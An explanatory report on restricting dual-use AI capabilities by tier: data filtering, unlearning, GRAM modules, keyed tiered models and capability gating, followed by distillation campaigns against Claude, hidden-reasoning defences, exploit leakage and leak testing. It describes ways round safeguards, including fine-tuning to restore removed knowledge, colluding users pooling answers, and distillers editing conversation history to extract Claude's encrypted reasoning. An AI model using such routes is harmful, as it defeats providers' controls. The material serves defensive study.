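*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filters targeted harmless biology knowledge that stands in for knowledge about biological weapons. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last phase of training, a lighter version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtered models did poorly on tests of the target subject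 and as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Attackers can usually undo those added safeguards within several hundred training steps.

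However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. In an online discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, one commenter argued that removing this knowledge from the model still helps, because the attacker has to supply a lot of text and a provider that runs the model itself can look for such material in requests.

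Later tests give more mixed results on whether filtering survives fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on educational web pages after removing the most medical ones. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a filtered model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That figure is hard to compare with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because they tested whether models could answer questions about the subject. Predicting medical papers probably depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering worked well in models of proteins but did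 not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi made the attack harder by adding suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage increased with model size, from a factor of three at 113 million parameters. But a shelf of novels contains about 2.1 million tokens, so suppression would slow down an attacker who has the weights but probably not stop one.

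For access tiers, the larger obstacle is cost. A provider that restricts four subjects and wants to grant access to each one separately needs 16 models to cover every combination, and pretraining even one frontier model is extremely expensive.

### Why unlearning is easy to undo

Unlearning would take much less compute. The developer pretrains one model on everything, copies it, and trains the copy to do badly at the restricted subject. One method, RMU, pushes the copy's internal activity on that subject towards a random pattern. Another, MaxEnt, trains the copy to spread its guesses on that subject as evenly as possible.

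Both can produce a model that fails tests on the subject while its weights still hold much of the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to their largest filtered model, which then did worse on medical questions than the model they had trained with suppression. Yet it caught up with the unfiltered model on medical papers after about 150,000 tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 2.1 million for the suppressed model. A bad test score is therefore weak evidence that a capability is gone. Researchers fine-tune models to check, because a model quickly recovers knowledge that is still in its weights.

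An outsider who can only send requests cannot fine-tune the provider's copy, but a clever prompt may still draw out knowledge that remains in the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the paper behind AISI's findings, notes that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the lost capability at negligible cost.

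### GRAM: modules that a provider can remove

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the effect of many filtered models from a single training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), came from work by the company AE Studio with Anthropic.

A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several small groups of neurons beside that block, one group for each dual-use subject. The groups for one subject, taken across all the layers, form a module. The rest of the model is the core. Within each layer, the outputs simply add up:

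Layer output = core block + the modules that are switched on

The training rule depends on the kind of text in each batch.

- **Dual-use text, such as virology papers:** The core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result. The core learns from it only some of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment.
- **General text:** The core makes the prediction and always learns from the result. Some of the time (a fifth in the main experiment), a random module is also switched on and learns too.

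Most virology-specific knowledge should therefore end up in the virology module. After training, the provider can delete that module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory.

The separation is cleanest if the core never learns from dual-use text, but the model is then worse at general text and at the subjects it is meant to keep. If the core always learns from that text, virology knowledge spreads through the whole model. Switching on random modules during general training trains the core to work with or without them. When Roland and colleagues left this step out, general performance fell whenever a module was on. When they did it on every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules and performed badly without them.

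Roland and colleagues score models by their compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the text. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the model should keep and as low as possible for those it should lack.

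Their first test used two million short children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. The models had only 26 million parameters.

| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, while the unlearned model recovered almost completely. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, probably because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English.

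The second test trained 800-million-parameter models on more realistic text, with 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four specialised domains. Three of the domains were virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, mostly research papers. The fourth was code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. GRAM again matched data filtering on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each version.

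A simpler method did equally well in that comparison. It trains a core on filtered text and then adds a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for each dual-use subject. GRAM did better when Roland and colleagues switched on several subjects at once, because its modules worked together without any loss while the adapters interfered with one another. A provider that wants all 16 combinations of four subjects would need modules that work together in this way.

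GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering let unlabelled virology papers through as general text, and the resulting model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Once a module has started to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found a similar effect with an earlier method that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. This advantage could matter a great deal, because no developer can label a whole pretraining collection without mistakes.

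Finally, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. The results at the two largest sizes are less certain because they trained only one model per method there. They also point out that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which would matter to a provider but doesn't show up in the compute ratio. The larger models fall further behind ordinary models of their own size, but those ordinary models have improved too.

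The fine-tuning attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover part of the capability even from filtered models. They measured only how well the models predict text. Nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions without disturbing the separation.

Cybersecurity may be especially hard to confine to a module. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while nearly all the ordinary code stayed in the core. Deleting the module would therefore leave the coding skill that also helps with exploits. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and is not sure it ever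 will. For now, it relies on refusals and classifiers.

### Tiered Language Models: a key to published weights

GRAM's modules are useful for tiers only if the provider controls who gets them. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models, whose complete weights are published. Anyone can run the weights as they are, but only people with a secret key can unlock the restricted capability.

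The key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges a small group of weights in one layer with a matching group in another. Together, the swaps move about 5% of the model's weights. The weights keep their values, but their new positions change what the model computes.

Swapping weights in an ordinary model would ruin it, so El Feghali and colleagues trained both arrangements from the start.

1. They pretrained the model on public text in both arrangements. The movable 5% learned only from predictions made with the key applied, while the other 95% learned from both arrangements. The public arrangement therefore came to rely mostly on the weights that stay in place.
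2. They then froze the 95% and trained the movable weights on private data, with the key applied. A penalty discouraged any change in the public arrangement's predictions.

The second stage minimises this total, in which β sets the strength of the penalty:

Total loss = loss on private data with the key + β × change in the public predictions

El Feghali and colleagues ran three tests for leaks into the public arrangement. They trained a 650-million-parameter model on Spanish text, and it improved at Spanish only with the key. They trained a model of the same size to follow instructions, and its win rate on a standard test rose from about 50% to more than 85% with the key but fell to about 15% in the public arrangement. A 180-million-parameter model memorised 400 invented biographies, and it recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

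They also attacked the biography model, assuming the attacker has all the published weights but not the full key. In one attack, they fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies to see whether it would recall the other half. It recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. In another, they applied only part of the key, and the model recalled almost nothing until they had more than 90% of the correct swaps. In a third, they looked for unusual weights and could partly identify which ones the key moves, but not where it moves them.

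These results are encouraging for protecting secrets, such as a company's private records, but they are weaker evidence about skills. Each biography was independent of the others, so learning 200 of them did not help the model learn the rest, whereas learning to exploit 200 software flaws teaches a lot about exploiting the next one. The public arrangement also memorised the biographies it trained on as fast as an ordinary model did. An attacker with suitable training data could therefore teach it a restricted skill without the key.

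El Feghali and colleagues did not try more adaptive attacks, such as a systematic search for the right swaps, and they offer no mathematical proof of security. The key is also easy to share. For the 650-million-parameter model it is about 13 kilobytes, so an approved user could email it to a friend. The provider could not cancel it as it would an API key, because everyone already has the weights it unlocks.

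The method requires little extra computation. Training the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation used in pretraining, and the public arrangement needs about 6% more steps to do as well as an ordinary model. El Feghali and colleagues also built a version with three restricted tiers, each including everything in the tiers below it.

### Capability gating: a different setting for each user

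Vanagas and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the provider's server and running them differently for each user. A layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. They replace W with the product of two tables, B × A. Table A breaks the input down into a list of components, and B builds the output from them. Keeping only the first 500 components lowers the rank of the matrix B × A to 500, which limits what the layer can compute. After some extra training, the model still works when a few of its layers run at a lower rank.

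Each layer that the provider can adjust in this way contributes one or more controls, and each control has several levels. A configuration, c, sets a level c(k) for every control k. One configuration is below another if none of its levels is higher. Any two configurations can be combined in two ways:

- **Meet:** take the lower level for each control, so (c ∧ c′)(k) = min(c(k), c′(k)).
- **Join:** take the higher level for each control, so (c ∨ c′)(k) = max(c(k), c′(k)).

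Mathematicians call a set with these two operations a lattice. The meet of two configurations is the highest one below both, and the join is the lowest one above both.

Suppose a model has two controls with levels from 0 to 10. Biology depends on the first control and cybersecurity on the second. The provider denies biology to Ana and cybersecurity to Ben.

| | Control 1 (biology) | Control 2 (cybersecurity) |
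|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 10 |
| Ana | 3 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 4 |
| Meet of the two | 3 | 4 |
| Join of the two | 10 | 10 |

A third user, Chloe, is under both limits, so she gets the meet and can do neither kind of work well. Ana and Ben can get around their limits if Ana sends Ben her biology questions and he sends her his cybersecurity questions. Together they regain both subjects, and their join is the full model. They may still struggle with a task that needs both skills in a single answer, because neither of them is running the full model. But a provider that expects some users to collude should check what is possible at their join, as well as what each of them can do alone.

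In Chloe's case, we need to know whether adding a second limit weakens the first and how much useful ability she loses. Vanagas and colleagues prove that each limit still holds when they are combined, as long as lowering a control never makes the model better at a restricted subject. Real models do not quite meet this condition, since lowering a single control raised accuracy on some subject in 383 of 2,016 measurements. The problem was smaller for combined limits, which restored at most 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on held-out questions.

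No similar guarantee exists for useful ability, because two limits that each look harmless can do damage together. For example, if the model's margin in favor of the right answer to a history question is 3, and each limit reduces it by 2, either limit alone leaves a margin of 1 and the model still answers correctly. Both together leave a margin of −1, and the model gets the question wrong.

Vanagas and colleagues tested gating on Qwen3-1.7B, a downloadable model with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave it 84 controls with ten levels each, which makes 10⁸⁴ possible configurations, and searched a shortlist for settings that suppressed biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They used only half of the test questions for the search. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the other half.

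| Limit | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related college subjects | Unrelated subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09× |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10× |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12× |
| All three (the meet) | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of ordinary text, so a higher value means that it writes less fluently.

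The limits barely worked. The biology limit reduced accuracy on dual-use biology questions from about 65% to 61%, where guessing would score 25%. The cybersecurity limit made the model slightly better at cybersecurity. The limits were also not specific to their subjects, since all three reduced biology accuracy by almost the same amount. Under all three, the model would score about four points lower in other subjects and write noticeably worse, while keeping most of the restricted knowledge.

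The settings had looked much better on the questions that guided the search, where the chemistry limit removed 16.0 points. A search over so many settings can easily find one that happens to make the model fail those particular questions. Vanagas and colleagues split the questions into two halves beforehand to expose this effect, and other tests of access control would benefit from doing the same.

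They repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size from a different family. The chemistry limit raised its accuracy in chemistry by about four points. No single limit changed the model's results in unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by about 17, much as the history example would suggest.

### The methods compared

The table summarises the methods and the evidence for them. Only Vanagas and colleagues analyse collusion, so the other entries in the collusion column are inferred from how each method works.

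| Method | Against someone who can only send requests | Against fine-tuning | Against users who pool answers | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | Strong, unless the request supplies the missing knowledge | Mixed results; suppression helps | No protection | One pretraining run per version | 6.9 billion parameters (1 billion with suppression) |
| Unlearning | Moderate; jailbreaks may recover the capability | Weak | No protection | A short extra training run per version | 1 billion |
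| GRAM | Close to filtering, judged by text prediction | Close to filtering in a small attack | No protection | One pretraining run for all versions | 5 billion |
| Tiered Language Models | No leaks in three tests | Protects hidden facts; attackers can still teach new skills | Pooling adds nothing beyond the highest member's tier, but that member can share the key | About 5% more pretraining, plus training on private data | 650 million |
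| Capability gating | Weak on held-out questions | None; the provider must keep the weights | No protection | About 45 hours of computing on single chips, using an existing model | 1.7 billion |

No method can stop two users with different permissions from pooling their answers, because each user has a right to the answers they receive. None of these methods can stop people from using borrowed accounts either, because the provider still has to serve the full version to vetted users.

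GRAM looks the most promising for a provider that keeps its weights private. It works nearly as well as filtering at a fraction of the cost, and it lets the provider grant access to subjects one at a time. However, the developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining, so if a finished model turns out to have an unexpected dangerous skill, there is no module to delete. Unlearning and gating can start from a finished model, but they are the two weakest methods in the table.

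All of these models are tiny by current standards. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Qwen 3 235B, which is downloadable, has 235 billion parameters, 47 times as many as the largest GRAM model and about 360 times as many as the largest Tiered Language Model. Even GPT-2, from 2019, had more than twice as many as the largest Tiered Language Model.

Size also limits what researchers can test. El Feghali and colleagues used Spanish and invented biographies because their models were too small to test sensitive capabilities directly. To test whether GRAM removes the ability to write a working browser exploit, researchers need a model that would otherwise have it. Mythos 5.1 can write such exploits, but an experiment at that scale would require a company to pretrain a frontier model with removable modules and risk making the model worse.

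## Can a restricted capability leave through the model's answers?

Access controls determine who may send a request and what the model may answer, but not what happens to the answer afterwards. Even when every login and filter works as intended, another developer can collect thousands of answers and train a model on them, or a vetted user's finished exploit can reach someone who was never vetted.

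### How distillation copies a capability

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher model.

1. The student's developer gathers tasks, such as programming problems or records of real users' conversations.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out poor answers and tidies the rest.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the saved answers token by token.

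The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so the student learns to produce answers that score well. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to rivals using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude against its terms of service, not to this routine practice.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach a solution, which a final answer alone does not. The campaigns Anthropic has found concentrated on reasoning, coding, data analysis and long tasks with software tools. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's own research found large gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

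A narrow skill is harder to copy if it never appears in the answers. A student model trained only on Fable's ordinary programming help gets no examples of exploits. But reasoning carries over between subjects, and Anthropic found that a distilled model can get closer to dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about either. This matters for access tiers because it would let a restricted skill spread through answers that there was no reason to filter. Anthropic gave no figures for the size of the effect.

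Safeguards transfer worst from a model to a student trained on its answers. Safety classifiers stay on the provider's servers, so the student cannot learn them from answers. It could learn to refuse harmful requests if the saved answers included refusals, but its developer has little reason to keep those. The developer may add its own safeguards, but anyone can remove them if it publishes the weights.

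Copying answers that the public can already get leaks a restricted capability only if some of those answers should have been blocked, or if a model trained on them improves enough in general to exceed what the public tier allows in hacking or biology. Every campaign Anthropic has described targeted its public models, and by September it had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

### The campaigns of 2026

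Anthropic's first report, published in February, covered three Chinese companies that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Its September report covered seven. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges (each a request and its answer) that Anthropic attributed to each company.

| Company and its models | February account | September report | Accounts or method in the September report |
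|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 accounts in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | A network of 5,380 accounts |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Forwarded some customers' requests to Claude |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 accounts in one ten-day operation |
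| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 accounts |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Ran a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Bought other people's conversations with Claude |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the letter's figures as more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, from 22 April to 5 June. That period overlaps with the September report's, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice.

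Some companies got realistic training tasks from their own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and used such exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their sessions through Claude to make training data.

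OpenAI made similar accusations that February in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In testimony to the same committee, Mahmood quotes OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also warned that copying often removes safeguards, which could spread misuse in biology and chemistry. Google also published a report on distillation attempts this year.

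On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists five already named in Anthropic's reports (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai) and a new one, StepFun. The agencies described DeepSeek campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not allege that it had directed them.

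None of the six companies replied to The Next Web. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June either, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry, responding on the industry's behalf, called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice everywhere, and pointed out that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The last point is fair but limited, because many Chinese models are free to download, whereas Anthropic is complaining about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

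The ministry had made much the same argument in July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. In a statement translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied any such distillation by Chinese companies but also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several outside researchers saw no evidence for the US claim and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the September advisory gave no evidence either.

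The evidence that the companies collected answers is stronger than the evidence that any particular model's abilities came from them. Anthropic linked accounts to companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, and outsiders cannot check its logs. However, Toner (2026), a policy researcher who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. How much they gained is harder to establish, because a developer that distils also trains on other data and improves its methods.

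### Making the answers harder to copy

When Fable's classifiers flag a request as part of a distillation attempt, an Opus model answers it instead, as with requests about hacking, so the student model learns from a weaker teacher. This protects only Fable's advantage over Opus, and most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report were already targeting Opus.

The three agencies suggested going further by subtly altering suspected distillers' answers without telling them. A distiller who sees a fallback knows to discard the answer, whereas a hidden change could spoil the training data. But if the classifier flagged an honest customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers and never find out. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong trade-off" when it dropped its hidden limits on frontier-model requests in June (WinBuzzer, 2026). Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll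 never know* quotes a system card passage showing that the company had meant the distillation fallback to be visible from the start.

Other defences hide the reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which gives a student model less to learn from. The API returns the full reasoning only as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Distillers found that they could get Claude to print the block's contents by editing the earlier conversation.

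Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the API now guards against distillation. The API checks that each block of saved reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, this check covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because new accounts produce the most distillation-related abuse. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all API accounts. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Claude can also read a block only when it comes from the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller who loses an account cannot simply reuse its saved reasoning on the next one.

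This also burdens honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages to save space or change tools partway through a task, and developers may have to rewrite those programs. They can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then use many more tokens to redo it.

The exemption for older accounts leaves a gap because distillers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, many of which had accounts before 31 August. Opus 5.5 therefore remains open to this kind of editing from a stolen older account, even though it is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.1. Even if the reasoning were perfectly hidden, the final answers would still be useful for training.

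Account clustering, the last main defence, looks for a campaign across many accounts. At its peak Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 850 per account. A programmer with several coding agents might send as many, so each account may look normal on its own, but thousands of accounts look suspicious when they share payment methods, keep the same hours and send variations of one prompt. Anthropic tries to trace such a cluster to an organisation and act against all of it, and it can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity. Anthropic also applies the 30-day data retention for Mythos to Fable, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

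### Do the defences work?

The best evidence comes from Zhipu, which set out to copy cybersecurity skills from other models before releasing GLM 5.3. It turned public collections of software flaws into hacking exercises and tried them on Fable, but gave up on that model because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Those safeguards kept the restricted skill out of Zhipu's training data. Zhipu's employees then sought similar skills from another US company's top model and from Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Opus 4.6 has no filters that block cyber requests, as Anthropic noted when it launched Fable 5.

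The defences around hidden reasoning did less well. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A defence that stops 99% of techniques does little against an attacker who can cheaply test them all and repeat the best one.

Bans have disrupted the largest campaigns only briefly. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. The September report lists about 190 million exchanges, up from 16 million in February, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic introduced preserved thinking after all of these campaigns, so they don't show whether it works.

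The US government plans to share what it knows about the distillation campaigns with AI companies, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would worry Chinese labs much. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes a more hopeful White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, who argues that as detection improves, companies that build on distillation should have little confidence in their models' reliability. His prediction is about future models, and a student model that has already learned from Claude keeps what it learned, whatever Anthropic does to the accounts.

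### When the finished product travels

Suppose Joan Petrie's testing firm uses its Red Team Access to write an exploit for a client, and a thief copies the file. The thief can use the exploit without an Anthropic account on any system that still has the flaw. This theft spreads less of the capability than distillation does, because the thief still can't write the next exploit. Anthropic can revoke the firm's access, but that won't disable the stolen file. Losing an attack tool is worse than losing an exploit for one flaw, because the thief can use the tool against many targets.

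A written report can be almost as useful. A good one gives the flaw's location and the steps an attacker would take, because the people repairing it need both. Criminals already look for such reports. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions while preparing attacks on specific companies.

Even a software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed and work out where the flaw was. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then exposed. Attackers raced to exploit flaws this way long before language models, but the work took skill and time. In an Anthropic test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, Axios reported in June.

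A single software flaw is a small sample, and an exploit is only part of an attack. Still, a hospital may need days or weeks to test an update and install it on every machine, so it hardly matters whether the exploit takes 31 minutes or ten hours.

### When to publish

The main safeguard for this second route is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details until a patch is out or a deadline, commonly 90 days, passes. Many finders also wait some weeks after the patch before publishing a working exploit, so that users have time to update.

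Such rules depend on makers repairing flaws about as fast as people report them, and AI has upset that balance. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is about 4% fixed, though the true share may be higher if the ledger lags behind the repairs, and some of the reports were probably recent. But thousands of descriptions of real flaws may be in maintainers' inboxes and bug trackers, where one stolen password could expose many of them at once.

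Publishing all the unrepaired flaws after 90 days would show attackers where to break in. Waiting is also risky, because other people with capable models are searching the same software. If attackers independently found 1% of the 4,866 flaws each month, they would have about 145 after three months and about 550 after a year. Meanwhile, users would not know to switch off a vulnerable feature or watch for intruders, and the software's makers would feel less pressure to repair it quickly.

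Better models make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw during the delay before disclosure, which favours a shorter deadline. They also overwhelm maintainers with reports, which favours a longer one. A single deadline for every flaw therefore makes less sense than it did. A finder might allow a volunteer project more time for an obscure bug and press a large company to repair a serious one within days.

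Software makers can also shorten the dangerous period after a patch. Automatic updates help most, since they reach many users before an attacker has finished comparing the old and new versions. Releasing several repairs together makes it a little harder to tell which change matters. Open-source projects often add a repair to their public code days before they release the new version, so an attacker who watches the code can start work while users have nothing to install. Keeping the repair private until release day would close that gap, but fewer volunteers would check whether it works.

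## How are leaks found?

A provider can find some leaks before the public does by using test accounts to request work that those accounts should be refused. Other leaks appear only when real people use the model, because these tests don't reproduce behavior such as an employee lending out a password.

### Testing every tier through every channel

A cross-tier test before release has four steps.

1. Choose tasks that only some tiers allow, such as writing exploits for flaws planted in practice software.
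2. Write down which tiers should get them, in every channel.
3. Set up a test account for each combination of tier and channel, and send the same tasks through all of them.
4. Compare the results with the expected permissions.

Suppose a provider uses Anthropic's tiers and has 300 exploit-writing tasks, which Red Team Access allows and Defense Access does not. The table shows how many working exploits each test account obtained.

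| Test account | Expected | Enterprise app | API | Cloud marketplace | Partner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | Blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Blocked | 0 | 0 | **241** | 0 |
| Red Team Access | Allowed | 243 | 238 | 240 | 242 |

Defense Access has leaked exploit writing on the cloud marketplace. The number of exploits there nearly matches the number for Red Team Access, so the marketplace is probably applying the higher tier's settings to every account with a grant. A weak classifier would more likely have let through only a few exploits, spread across several channels. The engineers should check the grants before they retrain anything.

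Testers also have to record which model wrote each answer, because an exploit from the Opus model that Fable falls back to does not show that Fable's filter failed. A low count in the bottom row would also be a fault, though not a leak. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

Any change to a model, filter or product can break a previously correct cell. Between late August and early November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of Fable, began allowing searches for flaws in source code, and split its cyber programme into three tiers. Each change required a new test run. Allowing the searches and splitting the programme also changed what some accounts should get, so the expected results needed rewriting before those runs.

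### How many trials are enough?

A wrong grant shows up within the first few requests, but a filter that fails rarely can pass a short test. If 1% of attempts get through, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 299

If one attempt in 100 leaks, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. For other small leak rates, the number of attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. A leak rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 240,000 across the eight cells that should be blocked. A provider could send a handful of requests through every cell after each small product change and save the long runs for new models and filters.

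Three hundred copies of one prompt mostly test that prompt, so they don't count as 300 independent attempts. Plainly worded tasks also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, which take skilled testers to find. And because every account in the table belongs to the provider, even a perfect result cannot show that real accounts are held by the right people.

### Watching accounts in use

Location and volume are the simplest warning signs. If an analyst's account sends requests from Leeds at noon and from Lisbon ten minutes later, someone may have stolen the login, though the analyst may have switched on a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another place). If a key's traffic suddenly jumps from its usual 200 requests a day to 20,000, a reseller may have added it to a pool. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved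 stolen or misused business credentials, which are hard to spot without watching for abnormal behaviour.

The number of requests per account is a poor sign of a leak when a campaign uses enough accounts. Going by the figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many office workers send.

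Overlapping conversations, changes of language and activity at all hours can also be signs that several people are using one account. But people share AI accounts for ordinary reasons. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) identifies four kinds of sharing, depending on whether the owner still uses the account and whether the users split the cost. A couple sharing an account is a leak only if the account has restricted capabilities, such as those that come with Defense Access.

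The provider can also compare a vetted user's requests with the work described in their application. Marlow Bank's testers have approval to attack the bank's own systems, so questions about a hospital's network would look suspicious. They could still be legitimate, because Anthropic counts independent bug-bounty research as internal use, and that research often concerns other companies' software. The provider therefore has reason to ask the bank about the mismatch before banning anyone.

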